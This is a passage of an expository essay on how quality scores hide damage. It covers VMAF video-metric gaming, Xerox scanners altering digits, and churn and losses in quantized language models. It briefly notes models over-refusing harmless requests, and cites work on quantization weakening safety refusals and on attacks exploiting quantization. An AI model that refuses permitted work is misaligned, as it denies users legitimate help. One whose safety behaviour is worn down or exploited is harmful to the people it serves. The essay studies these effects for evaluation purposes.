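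With luma at its finest setting, Chen and colleagues raised the chroma setting by 6 or 12, which doubles or quadruples the rounding step. This saved about 2.5 to 17.2 per cent of the bits, and viewers perceived no loss. In a separate demonstration, they coarsened the chroma of a test clip as far as the standard allows, which made the file 36 per cent smaller. The damage was obvious when they displayed each chroma channel alone as a grey picture, but they saw no difference in the full-colour video.

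At low bitrates, the ratings sometimes dropped sharply after a slight increase in chroma quantization. Chen and colleagues noticed stronger colour shifts in these videos and suggest that the extra rounding had affected the broad, slowly varying parts of the colour, to which people may be more sensitive. The savings were also smaller at low bitrates. Viewers disagreed most about clips that combined clean luma with badly damaged chroma, which they would rarely have seen before. Two viewers failed the colour-vision test, but both could still see the colour damage.

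The following table shows how well VMAF and other metrics predicted viewers' ratings. It gives rank correlations, where 1 means that the metric puts the videos in the same order as the viewers did. The colour-aware VMAF is Chen and colleagues' own version, with two chroma features added. iCID is an older metric for still pictures that takes colour into account. The last column averages the results on eight other collections of rated videos, in which colour rarely degrades independently of brightness.

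| Metric | Colour experiment | Average on the eight other collections |
|---|---|---|
| VMAF v0 | 0.612 | 0.844 |
| Colour-aware VMAF | 0.821 | 0.840 |
| iCID | 0.890 | about 0.75 |

VMAF v0 did worst on the clips with clean luma and the coarsest chroma. In a further test on 15 public clips, its score stayed flat as the chroma deteriorated, which follows from how the metric works. It was not unusually bad, since none of the 13 existing metrics and variants compared, apart from iCID and the colour-aware VMAF, scored much above 0.6 on the colour experiment.

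The last column is the more instructive one, I think, for anyone who builds evaluations, because the colour-aware version does slightly worse there.

An engineer who tested both versions only on those eight collections would have concluded that colour features add nothing. The gap became measurable only after someone made videos in which colour alone deteriorated.

The first colour-aware version tracked the colour experiment even better, with a correlation of 0.880, but its correlation fell to 0.692 on a collection where nearly half the videos contain simulated network errors. To limit the influence of the chroma features, Chen and colleagues rounded them to eight levels. They accepted a lower correlation of 0.822 on the colour experiment to raise the correlation on the other collection to 0.740. They also rejected a version that reached 0.730 on the colour experiment, because its predicted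 quality did not fall consistently as the chroma got coarser.

The experiment suggests that viewers often notice no loss when an encoder stores colour more coarsely, and that a metric penalising every chroma error equally would make encoders waste bits. But VMAF v0 gives the same score whether the coarser chroma is harmless or plainly visible, so an engineer who relied on it to save bits could not tell from the score when to stop.

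### Raising the score without better compression

The colour experiment altered something that VMAF v0 does not measure. Other researchers have exploited the allowance for enhancement in VIF and DLM, two of its component metrics. Li's memo, written at Netflix, demonstrates the effect on the first frame of a standard test clip. Sharpening exaggerates edges, and histogram equalization spreads the brightness values over a wider range. Both increase contrast without adding information about the original. The last two rows compare encodes of the same frame by libaom, an encoder for the AV1 video format, with and without a mode that Google had added to raise VMAF scores.

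| Version of the frame | VMAF v0 | VMAF v0 with enhancement gains disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Histogram equalized | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary encode | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| VMAF-tuned encode | 104.8 | 87.7 |

VMAF normally caps scores at 100, but Li turned the cap off to show the full effect. With the cap on, the sharpened frame, the equalized frame and the tuned encode would all have scored 100, higher than the untouched original. The sharpened frame's gain came from DLM, which rose to 1.07 and outweighed a drop in VIF at all four scales. Equalization raised all five features above 1.

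The right-hand column uses Li's proposed fix, the no-enhancement-gain mode (NEG), which reverses the order of the two encodes. NEG limits the gain *g* in VIF to 1 and stops DLM from counting more detail than the original had. Li tested it against viewers' ratings on two collections of ordinary compressed videos. Scores typically dropped by 1 to 3 points, but their correlation with the ratings was the same as before.

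One frame is weak evidence, and Li made both encodes at the same quality setting, which does not guarantee the same file size. No viewers compared them either, so the reversal shows only that two versions of a metric disagree. There is better evidence that most of the tuned mode's gain came from enhancement. *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (Siniukov et al., 2021) cites results from the mode's developers, who cut the bitrate by 37.91 per cent at the same VMAF score by processing the video before compression. Changing how the encoder allocated bits, which is closer to what people usually mean by better compression, cut it by 4.69 per cent.

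Siniukov and colleagues then collected 618 videos, applied common filters and used a search algorithm to find the settings that raised VMAF most. The most effective filter, which equalizes the histogram separately in each region of the picture, produced a median gain of 50.2 per cent and a maximum of 218.8 per cent. These figures overstate the practical problem, because an uncompressed video already scores close to 100 and such gains are possible only without the usual cut-off at 100. When the researchers also encoded videos at five bitrates, filtering still raised the score, generally by more at high bitrates, where scores are already closest to the cut-off.

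Siniukov and colleagues asked 114 people to compare pairs of images from six videos and choose the better one. The filters had raised VMAF by 46 per cent on average, but people preferred the original in 58.3 per cent of direct comparisons. The researchers took this to mean that the versions were mostly indistinguishable, but a small average loss of quality seems more likely. If the 1,584 responses were spread evenly over the possible pairs, more than 500 of them involved an original, and the preference would be hard to explain by chance.

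The average also hides differences between filters. Sharpening combined with a brightness adjustment looked worst. A tone-mapping filter, which redistributes light and dark, ranked above the original, so its higher score did match what people preferred. Whether this counts as an improvement depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a television may want the more attractive picture, while a film's director would probably want the one that matches the original. The paper similarly argues that because viewers tend to choose the more appealing image, a comparison of codecs also needs a metric that measures similarity to the source.

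NEG reduced the effect but did not remove it. The best combination of filters raised NEG scores by 5.93 per cent on average and by 23.6 per cent at most, and the increase exceeded 5 per cent in 15 of 22 videos. One possible reason, based on the VIF formula, is that compression usually weakens detail, which leaves a patch with a gain below 1. An encoder can then increase the contrast until the gain reaches 1 before the limit has any effect. In the earlier example, a patch whose detail has 80 per cent of its original strength has a VIF of 0.85, and strengthening the detail by a quarter raises the VIF to 1. But that change also brings the patch closer to the original, so some of the increases in NEG scores may be real improvements. Siniukov and colleagues say that videos tuned for NEG look better than videos tuned for plain VMAF, but they report viewers' choices only for the videos tuned for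 plain VMAF.

Developers have continued to tune encoders for VMAF. StreamingMeme's *Add and optimize tune VMAF mode* describes a mode for SVT-AV1, another AV1 encoder, that sharpens luma before compression. The mode does not run VMAF during encoding, because sharpening is already known to raise the score. However, it sharpens noisy frames less and adjusts chroma quantization to keep colour and brightness in balance.

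### How Netflix repaired the metric

Netflix released a new generation of *VMAF* models, called v1, in June 2026, according to the project page. The first problem that Bampis and colleagues discuss concerns a choice that Netflix makes for every video.

At low bitrates, a streaming company can send video at high resolution with heavy compression, which tends to produce visible blocks, or at lower resolution with lighter compression, which tends to look softer. Netflix uses VMAF to choose the bitrate at which to switch between them. Bampis and colleagues observed that with VMAF v0, the switch to the higher resolution tended to come too early, at bitrates where the compression damage could be annoying to watch. They attribute this partly to DLM, VMAF's measure of lost detail. Netflix took DLM from a method that measured both lost detail and impairments that the codec adds, such as the edges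 of blocks. VMAF v0 used only the first measure, and v1 restores the second.

This case is closer to the concern about AI benchmarks than the colour experiment or the sharpening tests. A metric with a missing component ranked the worse of two options higher in ordinary use, although nobody was trying to manipulate the score or had built unusual videos to expose a weakness. Bampis and colleagues do not say how often this happened or how much viewers minded, so the size of the loss is unknown.

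The other repairs address gaps that Netflix had known about for years. According to thenote.app's *VMAF v1*, a summary of the announcement, v1 includes a chroma feature, enables NEG by default and detects banding, in which a smooth gradient such as a clear sky breaks into visible stripes. *VMAF explained*, a handbook from the video software company Fora Soft, also lists banding, colour and NEG as built into the new models.

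Netflix had released the banding detector, CAMBI, as a separate tool in October 2021. It looks for small steps in brightness where banding is likely and uses properties of human vision to estimate whether people will see them. A detector alone does not show how much weight banding should have relative to other damage. *Banding vs. Quality* (2022) notes that earlier viewer tests were mostly used to train and test detectors and revealed little about how people perceive banding. For that paper, researchers mixed videos with known banding ratings into a set that Netflix had used to develop VMAF, so viewers judged banding alongside more familiar kinds of damage.

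Bampis and Li helped demonstrate the colour gap in 2020 and co-wrote the v1 announcement six years later. After finding such a gap, researchers must still find a feature that tracks the missing quality, decide how much it should count and check that it does not spoil predictions elsewhere, which was the difficulty Chen and colleagues ran into. Users also want to compare new scores with old ones. Netflix calibrated v1 to align with v0, as thenote.app reports, but two metrics can agree on average and still differ on the videos the new one was built to handle. Fora Soft still advises against mixing v0 and v1 scores.

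Another approach is to start with a model of vision that includes colour. *ColorVideoVDP* (2024) describes a metric based on measurements of how well people see contrast in brightness and colour, and how one masks errors in the other. Its developers trained it on common streaming distortions and on eight others that occur in virtual-reality and augmented-reality displays. They had to collect ratings of 336 videos with these display distortions, because a metric based on a model of vision still needs to be tested on new kinds of distortion.

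### When the viewer changes

The standard VMAF v0 model assumes a high-definition screen viewed from about three times its height. People usually hold a phone four or five screen heights away, so they see less of the damage in the same compressed file. Netflix accounted for this by passing the standard score through a correction curve, but Bampis and colleagues found it hard to extend that curve to other viewing conditions. In v1, the features themselves depend on viewing distance.

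The change is larger when the viewer is a machine. Pictures from cameras in factories and cars, for example, are analysed mainly by software, which need not depend on the details that people notice. In 2018, Zihao Liu and colleagues published DeepN-JPEG, a version of JPEG for image-recognition networks. It sets the step sizes from the statistics of the pictures instead of from experiments on human vision. At the same recognition accuracy, its files were about 3.5 times smaller than ordinary JPEG files. The standard tables had therefore used bits on detail that the networks did not need, while risking the loss of fine detail that they did need. Each set of step sizes is a set of weights for a particular user and task, so neither is better in general, and recognition accuracy does not show how a picture will look to a person.

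Neural codecs use trained networks to compress and reconstruct pictures, and some of them fill in missing detail with plausible new detail. JPEG pictures become blurred or blocky when they have too few bits, so the viewer can tell that something is missing, but a generative codec can produce a sharp picture in which something is wrong. The image forensics researchers Nora Hofer and Rainer Böhme call such errors miscompressions and proposed a taxonomy of them in 2024. They single out changes to symbols as high-impact, since a different letter or digit can change what a document or a road sign means. A metric that predicts how good a picture looks is poorly suited to finding these errors, because a picture that contains them may still look very good.

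### Scanners that changed numbers

Codecs that don't use neural networks can also change the content of an image. In August 2013, the German computer scientist David Kriesel reported that Xerox WorkCentre copier-scanners were changing numbers in documents. One building plan had three rooms with areas of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the scan showed 14.13 for all three. The digits were crisp and correctly aligned. Kriesel noticed the error because a room that was obviously larger than its neighbour had the smaller number.

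The errors came from how the machines used JBIG2, a compression standard for black-and-white pages. To save space, the encoder finds small patches of the page that look alike, stores one and reuses it in place of the others. This works well when the patches show the same character, but if the encoder accepts too loose a match, it can put an 8 where the page had a 6. Xerox at first pointed to a notice in the machines' settings that warned of character substitution in the strongest compression mode. Kriesel then reproduced the errors in higher-quality modes too, and Xerox acknowledged a software bug and issued a patch.

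An ordinary picture metric would miss such an error. An A4 page scanned at 200 dots per inch has nearly 3.9 million pixels. If turning a 6 into an 8 changed ten of them, the page's PSNR, the pixel-by-pixel measure described earlier, would be about 56 decibels, which would normally indicate an excellent copy. PSNR gives every pixel the same weight, although those ten determine which digit the reader sees. A blurred digit might change more pixels and score worse but do less harm, because the reader would know to check it.

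The Xerox case shows that a codec in ordinary office use produced serious errors that looked like clean copies, but not how often this happened. Nobody knows how many pages the affected machines scanned in the relevant modes, or how many numbers they changed. People mainly notice errors with absurd results, such as a large room labelled with a small area. A wrong digit in a plausible invoice may never be noticed, especially if the office has thrown away the paper. Reported cases therefore undercount the errors by an unknown amount, and they are probably more striking than typical ones.

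Estimating an error rate would require scanning pages with known contents and checking every character. Kriesel scanned test pages filled with numbers, which was enough to reproduce the fault and identify some of the conditions for it. But an error rate from such pages would apply only to their typeface, print size and resolution, and offices scan much more varied documents.

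## Experiments on compressed language models: equal scores, different answers

Compressing a model is the closest AI developers come to what a codec does, because the original remains available for comparison. A model with 175 billion parameters takes up 326 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, too much for a single graphics processor. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) reduced a model of that size to about 63 gigabytes by using 3 bits per parameter, and ran it on one processor.

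Developers usually check a compressed model by comparing its accuracy with the original's on a few benchmarks. Two models can have the same accuracy and still get different questions right, and there is now plenty of evidence that compressed models and their originals do this. It is harder to show that the compressed model is worse. Whether it is depends heavily on how many bits it keeps and what people ask it to do.

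### How GPTQ and AWQ limit the damage

The simplest way to quantize a model is to round its parameters as JPEG rounds its coefficients. Each group of parameters, often 128, shares one step size. With 4 bits, the stored whole numbers run from −7 to 7. If the largest parameter in the group is 0.7, the step is 0.1, and a parameter of 0.34 becomes 0.3. With 2 bits, the whole numbers run only from −1 to 1, so the step is 0.7 and the same parameter becomes 0.

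Plain rounding treats every parameter alike. GPTQ instead tries to preserve the output of each layer of the model on a sample of text, the calibration data mentioned earlier. Frantar and colleagues used 128 excerpts from randomly chosen web pages, each 2,048 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Let *W* be a layer's parameters, *Ŵ* the rounded parameters and *X* the inputs that reach the layer when the model reads the sample. GPTQ looks for rounded parameters that make

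‖*WX* − *ŴX*‖²

as small as it can. This is a weighted sum of errors, like the one a codec minimises, but the weights come from a sample of text rather than from tests on people.

GPTQ works through the model layer by layer. Within a layer, it takes one input at a time, rounds all the parameters that multiply it, and adjusts the parameters it has not yet rounded to compensate for the error. Suppose a layer adds up two inputs, each multiplied by 0.34, and the two inputs are always equal in the calibration text. The correct output is 0.68 times their shared value. Plain rounding to the nearest 0.1 turns both parameters into 0.3, which gives 0.6. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.3, adds the missing 0.04 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.38 to 0.4. This gives 0.7, which reduces the error from 0.08 to 0.02. But if a user's text activates only the second input, the error is 0.06, compared with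 0.04 for plain rounding. The compensation therefore helps on text like the calibration sample but can increase the error on other text.

GPTQ helps a great deal on ordinary text. Frantar and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, 4-bit GPTQ raised the perplexity of a 175-billion-parameter model from 8.34 to 8.37, while plain rounding raised it to 10.54. At 3 bits, GPTQ reached 8.68, while plain rounding made the model useless, with a perplexity above 7,000.

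Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, first asked which parameters most need protection. They rounded a 6.7-billion-parameter model to 3 bits but left 1 per cent of its channels at 16 bits. A channel is all the parameters that multiply the same input. They tried several ways of choosing that 1 per cent.

| Channels left at 16 bits | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 23.54 |
| 1% at random | 24.23 |
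| 1% with the largest parameters | 22.37 |
| 1% with the strongest typical inputs | 11.39 |
| All (the original model) | 10.86 |

Protecting the channels with the strongest inputs recovers nearly all of the loss, but mixing two number formats is awkward for the hardware. AWQ instead multiplies the parameters of an important channel by a factor *s* before rounding, then divides that channel's input by *s* when the model runs. The two changes would cancel exactly if nothing were rounded, so their only effect is to shrink the channel's rounding error to about 1/*s* of its previous size.

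Enlarging the parameters in important channels can make others less precise, because if an enlarged parameter becomes the largest in its group, the step size grows for the whole group. In the same model, doubling the important channels brought perplexity down to 11.92, but multiplying them by four brought it back up to 12.36. Like an encoder with a fixed bit budget, AWQ has to trade precision in some places for precision in others, so it searches for the scaling that gives the smallest output error on the calibration text.

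### When the calibration text is wrong for the user

Both methods give little weight to an input that the calibration text rarely activates. Every parameter still gets 3 or 4 bits, so such an input has larger errors but is not removed. Frantar and colleagues also add a small constant to every input's weight to keep the arithmetic stable.

Lin and colleagues calibrated a 3-bit model on either medical abstracts or office emails, then tested it on both. Calibrating on one kind of text and testing on the other raised perplexity by 0.5 to 0.6 with AWQ and by 2.3 to 4.9 with GPTQ. AWQ is less sensitive to this mismatch because it uses only the average strength of each input. GPTQ also relies on how the inputs vary together, as in the example with two equal inputs, and that pattern can change from one kind of text to another.

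Calibration text is usually English. In *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, Marie and Fujita (2025) tested whether this puts other languages at greater risk. They calibrated an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on English or Bengali, using a related method that also rounds important parameters more carefully. At 4 bits, the choice of language changed translation scores by at most 0.2 points. Bengali calibration improved the results only at 2 bits.

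The random choice of calibration text can change which compression method scores higher. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, drew five random sets of excerpts from the same collection of web pages and used each set to calibrate both GPTQ and AWQ. The experiment covered four models and two benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one model, the choice of excerpts changed GPTQ's accuracy on MMLU by 6.4 points. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, GPTQ scored higher with some excerpts and AWQ with others. A published comparison of the two methods based on a single calibration run may therefore be wrong about which is better.

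### Why gains and losses cancel

Frantar and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their tests covered the leading accuracy measures, and they called for a thorough study of secondary effects such as bias. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that accuracy scores could fail to reflect changes even on the benchmarks they summarise. They put the same questions to original and compressed models, mainly from the Llama 2 and Yi families, and counted the answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which they called flips. Other researchers call the share of changed items churn. Flips exclude switches from one wrong answer to another, which would raise the multiple-choice figures by about 20 to 40 per cent.

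Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within about 2 per cent of the original, while churn reached as much as 13.6 per cent. Only 8-bit GPTQ left nearly all the answers unchanged. Dutta and colleagues saw a similar effect when they removed layers from the end of a 13-billion-parameter model. As they removed more layers, its MMLU accuracy changed little, but churn rose almost linearly.

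The gains and losses balance surprisingly well. An MMLU question has one right option and three wrong ones, so a disturbance might be expected to make right answers wrong more easily than it makes wrong answers right. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the margin, the difference in probability between the model's top two options. A small disturbance can swap the two only when the margin is small, and margins tend to be smaller when the model is wrong. For the largest Llama 2 model on MMLU, the average margin was 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0 per cent of this model's right answers and 13.2 per cent of its wrong ones.

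Suppose a model with those rates gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. Compression breaks 30 of the right answers and changes 53 of the 400 wrong ones. If a third of the 53 become right, as they would by chance, the model gains about 18 right answers and its accuracy drops by 1.2 points. But when the model is wrong by a small margin, its second choice is often the right answer. If half of the 53 become right, the gains nearly offset the losses and accuracy drops by only about 0.4 points, although about 56 answers have switched between right and wrong.

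Multiple-choice accuracy depends only on which option the model ranks highest, so Dutta and colleagues also looked at free-form answers. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, with GPT-4 rating each answer out of 10. The largest Llama 2 model scored 7.43 and its compressed versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23, with bigger losses on the follow-up questions. The researchers also read the answers themselves and found that the 4-bit version rambled more and often ignored instructions. For instance, when asked for books published after 1980, it included some from 1954.

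Dutta and colleagues conclude that models whose answers change more after compression also write worse, at least among the larger models. In their tables, the link looks fairly loose. Among the compressed versions of one model, the version with the most changed MMLU answers scored 7.02 on MT-Bench, ahead of three others with fewer changes. A version of the smallest Llama 2 model changed 17 per cent of its right answers on MMLU and got the same MT-Bench score as the original. The researchers attribute the good results of some small compressed models to noise in GPT-4's ratings, which is plausible, but noise would affect the large models' ratings too. They don't report a second run of an unmodified model, which would show how much scores vary by chance.

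### Churn in published results

Singh looked for the same pattern in results others had already published. The collection has 1,707 pairs, each made up of a compressed model's result and the original model's result on the same test. About four fifths come from the archive of a public leaderboard and cover volunteers' quantized versions of models from around 2023. The rest come from one vendor's more recent versions of Llama 3.1.

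Across the whole collection, the median churn was 12 per cent and the median net accuracy change, in either direction, was 2.2 points. The vendor's models changed much less than the volunteers', with medians of 4.8 per cent and 0.9 points. Better compression had reduced both measures by about the same proportion, so churn was still about five times the net change in both groups.

The two accuracies were identical in 145 of the pairs, but in 128 of these the two models got different questions right. The most extreme case was a volunteer's 7-billion-parameter model on one MMLU subject with 198 questions. After compression, 34 answers (17.17 per cent) changed from right to wrong and another 34 from wrong to right, so accuracy stayed the same even though about a third of the results changed. Singh warns that the case comes from the noisier group and that exact ties are more likely on short tests.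 The original model may also have been weak in the subject. Two models guessing independently among four options would have the same expected accuracy but differ in correctness on 37.5 per cent of questions on average.

The factor of five also depends on the length of the tests. If answers flip at random in both directions, a longer test has a smaller net change but the same churn. With 12 per cent churn, random flips on a test of about 110 questions would typically produce a net change of 2.2 points, which is the median Singh found. Many of the tests are short, so much of the net change may be noise.

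Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model is as good as its original, taken from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation. None stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equal. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six cited a measured result. None of the sources released the models' answers to individual questions for the tests behind its claim, so outsiders could not calculate churn.

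Singh audits the evidence for the claims and does not call any of them false. Eleven claims came with enough information to judge whether the test was long enough to support equality within 2 points. Ten of those tests were long enough, and the one from the GPTQ paper was borderline. But these developers had not said what would count as failure or given others the means to check.

### Is a changed answer a worse one?

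A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that the flips amount to damage. If a model gives two options nearly equal probability, it may not matter much which one it picks, and the margin account implies that most flips happen in such cases. Chatbot users also already get varying answers from an unmodified model, because the software usually picks each word partly at random.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, measured this background variation by running an unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B, twice on the same prompts. On nine of 40 hard mathematics and programming problems (22 per cent), one run was right and the other wrong. A 4-bit version of the model differed from the first run in this way on only five. On the 27 mathematics problems, the first run solved 19 and the second 15. If the second run had come from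 a compressed model, an evaluator might well have blamed compression for the drop.

Evaluators usually score multiple-choice benchmarks by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the options. This involves no random choice, so rerunning the same model changes almost nothing, and the 22 per cent figure doesn't carry over directly. The changes in answers that Dutta and colleagues found are therefore a real effect of compression. Kaplan's result shows only that such changes may be no larger than the variation users already experience.

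To find out whether answers got worse, Kaplan used 220 prompts of five kinds and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate each answer from 1 to 7, without telling it which version had written the answer. The table gives the difference between each compressed version and the average of two runs of its unmodified original. The 4-bit versions use a common format called NF4.

| Prompts | Qwen, 4 bits | Qwen, 3 bits | Llama 3.1 8B, 4 bits | Llama 3.1 8B, 3 bits |
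|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prose | +0.09 | −0.46 | −0.11 | −1.49 |
| Chinese prose | −0.16 | −0.91 | −0.12 | −2.02 |
| Short programs | −0.06 | −0.84 | −0.17 | −3.11 |
| Arithmetic word problems | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| Hard mathematics and programming | +0.24 | −1.11 | −0.01 | −1.86 |
| All prompts | +0.01 | −0.70 | −0.10 | −1.84 |

Over all prompts, both 4-bit versions were equal to their originals within 0.3 points, a tolerance Kaplan set before the experiment. This null result is better controlled than the MT-Bench comparison. At 3 bits, both models were clearly worse, and Llama lost more than twice as much as Qwen.

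The arithmetic row shows how the choice of test can hide a loss. The 3-bit Qwen matched the original's outcome on 39 of the 40 arithmetic problems, but it passed only 2 of the 13 programming tasks with hidden tests, while the original passed 8. In another method of saving computation, Kaplan ran only the first 15 of the model's 28 layers for each new token, with regular corrections to its stored calculations. All 40 arithmetic outcomes stayed the same, but the number of hard mathematics problems solved fell from 19 to 6 out of 27.

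Counting changes also does not show where the damage is. Kaplan found that the 3-bit Qwen's word choices diverged more from the original's in English prose than in arithmetic, code or hard problems. Yet prose lost less than code or hard problems, presumably because one wording is often as good as another. In an earlier experiment, replacing a digit with a plausible alternative changed the judged outcome 23.3 per cent of the time, compared with 3.3 per cent for punctuation. The Xerox scanners had the same problem, since even a few wrong characters mattered a great deal.

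On this evidence, churn shows that two models differ, but other tests are needed to show whether the difference does harm. Dutta and colleagues likewise call flips only a warning that may or may not turn into visible degradation. Kaplan's null result also has limits, because it comes from two fairly small models tested on ordinary-length prompts, with 40 to 60 prompts of each kind.

### Long inputs

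On much longer inputs, the NF4 format that did so well in Kaplan's tests sometimes fails badly. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models on about 9,700 examples in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* One task was to find a piece of information hidden in a text of 64,000 or 128,000 tokens, in English or one of 25 other languages. NF4 cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on this task by 59 percentage points, while the similarly sized Qwen 2.5 72B gained 0.6 points.

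Across all tasks, including long-form writing, the average losses were smaller. Two 8-bit methods lost less than 1 point each. Among the 4-bit methods, AWQ lost 1.8 points, GPTQ 2.7 and NF4 6.9. Losses grew with the length of the input. Mekala and colleagues suggest that small rounding errors may build up in the numbers that encode each token's position.

Earlier evaluations of compressed models rarely used inputs of more than 2,000 tokens, so they could not have found this. The gap matters in practice because NF4 is the default 4-bit format in two widely used software libraries, and people often compress a model to make room for longer texts. Llama and Qwen also had very different results, so a successful test of one model is weak evidence about another.

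### Less common languages

*How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad study of how this kind of compression affects models across languages. For a 4-bit version of a model with 103 billion parameters, automatic tests showed a decline of 1.7 per cent in Japanese and 0.3 per cent in French. Native-level speakers who compared its answers with the original model's put the declines at 16.0 and 16.6 per cent. The researchers conclude that automatic measures severely underestimate the damage.

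These percentages are on different scales, however. The human figures appear to be rescaled win rates, on which a decline of 16 means that people preferred the quantized model's answer 42 per cent of the time instead of 50. Each set had only 150 prompts, so such a figure has a standard error of about 8. On an easier set of prompts, Japanese speakers slightly preferred the quantized model. The average decline over four languages other than English was 10.5 on the harder prompts and 4.1 on the easier ones. People probably noticed a loss that barely affected the automatic test scores, but we can't conclude from these numbers that it was ten times as large.

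Later studies covered languages that developers support less well. Marie and Fujita had five models translate between English and 55 languages, scoring the results with COMET, a metric trained on human ratings. Compressed to 2 bits, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost about 2 points translating into Japanese and French, and 17 points translating into Bengali and Malayalam. COMET points are not strictly comparable between languages, but a difference this large is hard to dismiss. At 4 bits, the larger models rarely lost more than a point, although one version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama lost 6.2 points translating from Zulu.

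The developer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 officially supports eight languages. Malayalam is not one of them, but the uncompressed model could translate from it to some extent. Compressing the model to 4-bit NF4 format lowered its translation score by 0.3 points from French, which is supported, and by 9.7 points from Malayalam. An evaluation restricted to the supported languages would have found almost no loss.

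English calibration text cannot explain this loss, since NF4 uses no calibration text. Neither does the 3-bit method under which Kaplan's Qwen model lost twice as much in Chinese as in English. A more likely explanation is that the models were weaker in these languages before compression. Marie and Fujita found that languages with lower original scores tended to lose more, which the margin account would also lead us to expect if models have smaller margins in their weaker languages. This differs from JPEG because nobody assigned Malayalam a small weight. The rounding applied the same rule to all parameters, yet it hurt Malayalam more than French.

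The pattern has exceptions. In the long-text task of Mekala and colleagues, NF4 lowered scores by an average of 14 points in well-resourced languages other than English but only 8.4 in poorly resourced ones. No 4-bit method lowered English scores by more than 4.6 points. The researchers found no consistent disadvantage for languages with non-Latin scripts. Kaplan cites a 2025 study by Borgersen and Goodwin that found no significant multilingual effect in a quantized 70-billion-parameter Llama. Kaplan suggests that large models tolerate 4-bit quantization better and that automatic benchmarks may be too insensitive to detect the loss. The first suggestion fits Marie and Fujita's translation results well, but not the collapse of a 70-billion-parameter model on long texts.

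### Rare cases

Researchers worried about rare cases before anyone was quantizing large language models. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) studied pruning, which makes a network smaller by deleting some of its parameters. They trained groups of image-recognition networks, with and without pruning, and recorded the label each group most often gave to each image. Where these labels differed between the two groups, pruning had a systematic effect. Two networks trained in the same way also sometimes disagree, so comparing groups served the same purpose as Kaplan's second run.

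According to Marchisio and colleagues, this and related work shows that compression harms performance on rare features more than on common ones. They cite a 2021 study by Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker in which pruned translation models kept their performance on common kinds of sentences but not on rare ones.

In larger models, compression does not always do the most harm to rare knowledge. Mekala and colleagues asked models for short biographies of 100 people and other named subjects, grouped by how often Wikipedia mentions them. Factual accuracy fell most, by 3.7 points, for the most frequently mentioned subjects. Accuracy on the obscure subjects was already low, so it had little room to fall, like an attribute near its floor in the theoretical models above. An average over rare cases can therefore look stable only because it was low before compression.

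Most of the decline in that test came from biographies with no checkable statements, which the scoring method counts as failures. Llama 3.1 70B wrote such a biography 29 per cent of the time in its original form and 52 per cent with NF4. Vague answers and false ones lower the score in the same way, but readers can notice a vague answer more easily, as they can a blurred digit in a scan.

### Refusing dangerous requests

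Accuracy benchmarks do not test whether a model refuses to help with something dangerous, so compression could change this without affecting the score. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), quantization generally weakens safety and the ability to follow instructions, but it can increase or decrease refusals. The paper cites a 2024 study by Hong and colleagues in which moderate 4-bit compression sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness. It also cites 2025 work by Lee on attacks that exploit quantization, in which 4-bit models kept much of their practical quality but still had considerable vulnerabilities. A good quality score is thus weak evidence about refusals, in line with the title of *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026).

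Models sometimes refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, so more refusals are not necessarily an improvement. An evaluation therefore has to count both the harmful requests a model answers and the harmless ones it refuses, or a model that refuses everything will look perfectly safe. It also needs a control, since an unmodified model may refuse a borderline request on one run and answer it on the next. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) addresses this by comparing quantization with other disturbances of matched size. If random noise shifts refusals just as much, the original model's refusals were already fragile, and a better compression method may not be enough to protect them.

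## Experiments on training: what changes when a model is optimised for a score

Unlike compression, further training can add abilities to a model, so the model can improve on the target without getting worse at anything else. In most experiments that check for such losses, researchers train a model further towards a target and test it before and after on qualities that the target leaves out.

The training is usually supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Testing a model before and after training can reveal that an ability got worse, but not that it would have improved under different training. To show that the training target caused a decline, researchers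 also need to train a control model on something else, because any further training might have had the same effect.

Declines have three possible causes, which call for different remedies. One is competition for limited capacity, when the target uses up parameters or training effort that other qualities need. This resembles a codec's allocation of bits, and a larger model should be less affected. Another is a target that rewards the wrong behaviour, as when sharpening raised VMAF scores. A better reward should help here, but more capacity doesn't. The third is disuse, when training overwrites abilities that the target doesn't exercise, even if the model has room for both. Including some training on the old abilities should prevent this. Codecs have no equivalent, since compressing one film doesn't damage another already on the disk.

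### Optimising against a model of people's preferences

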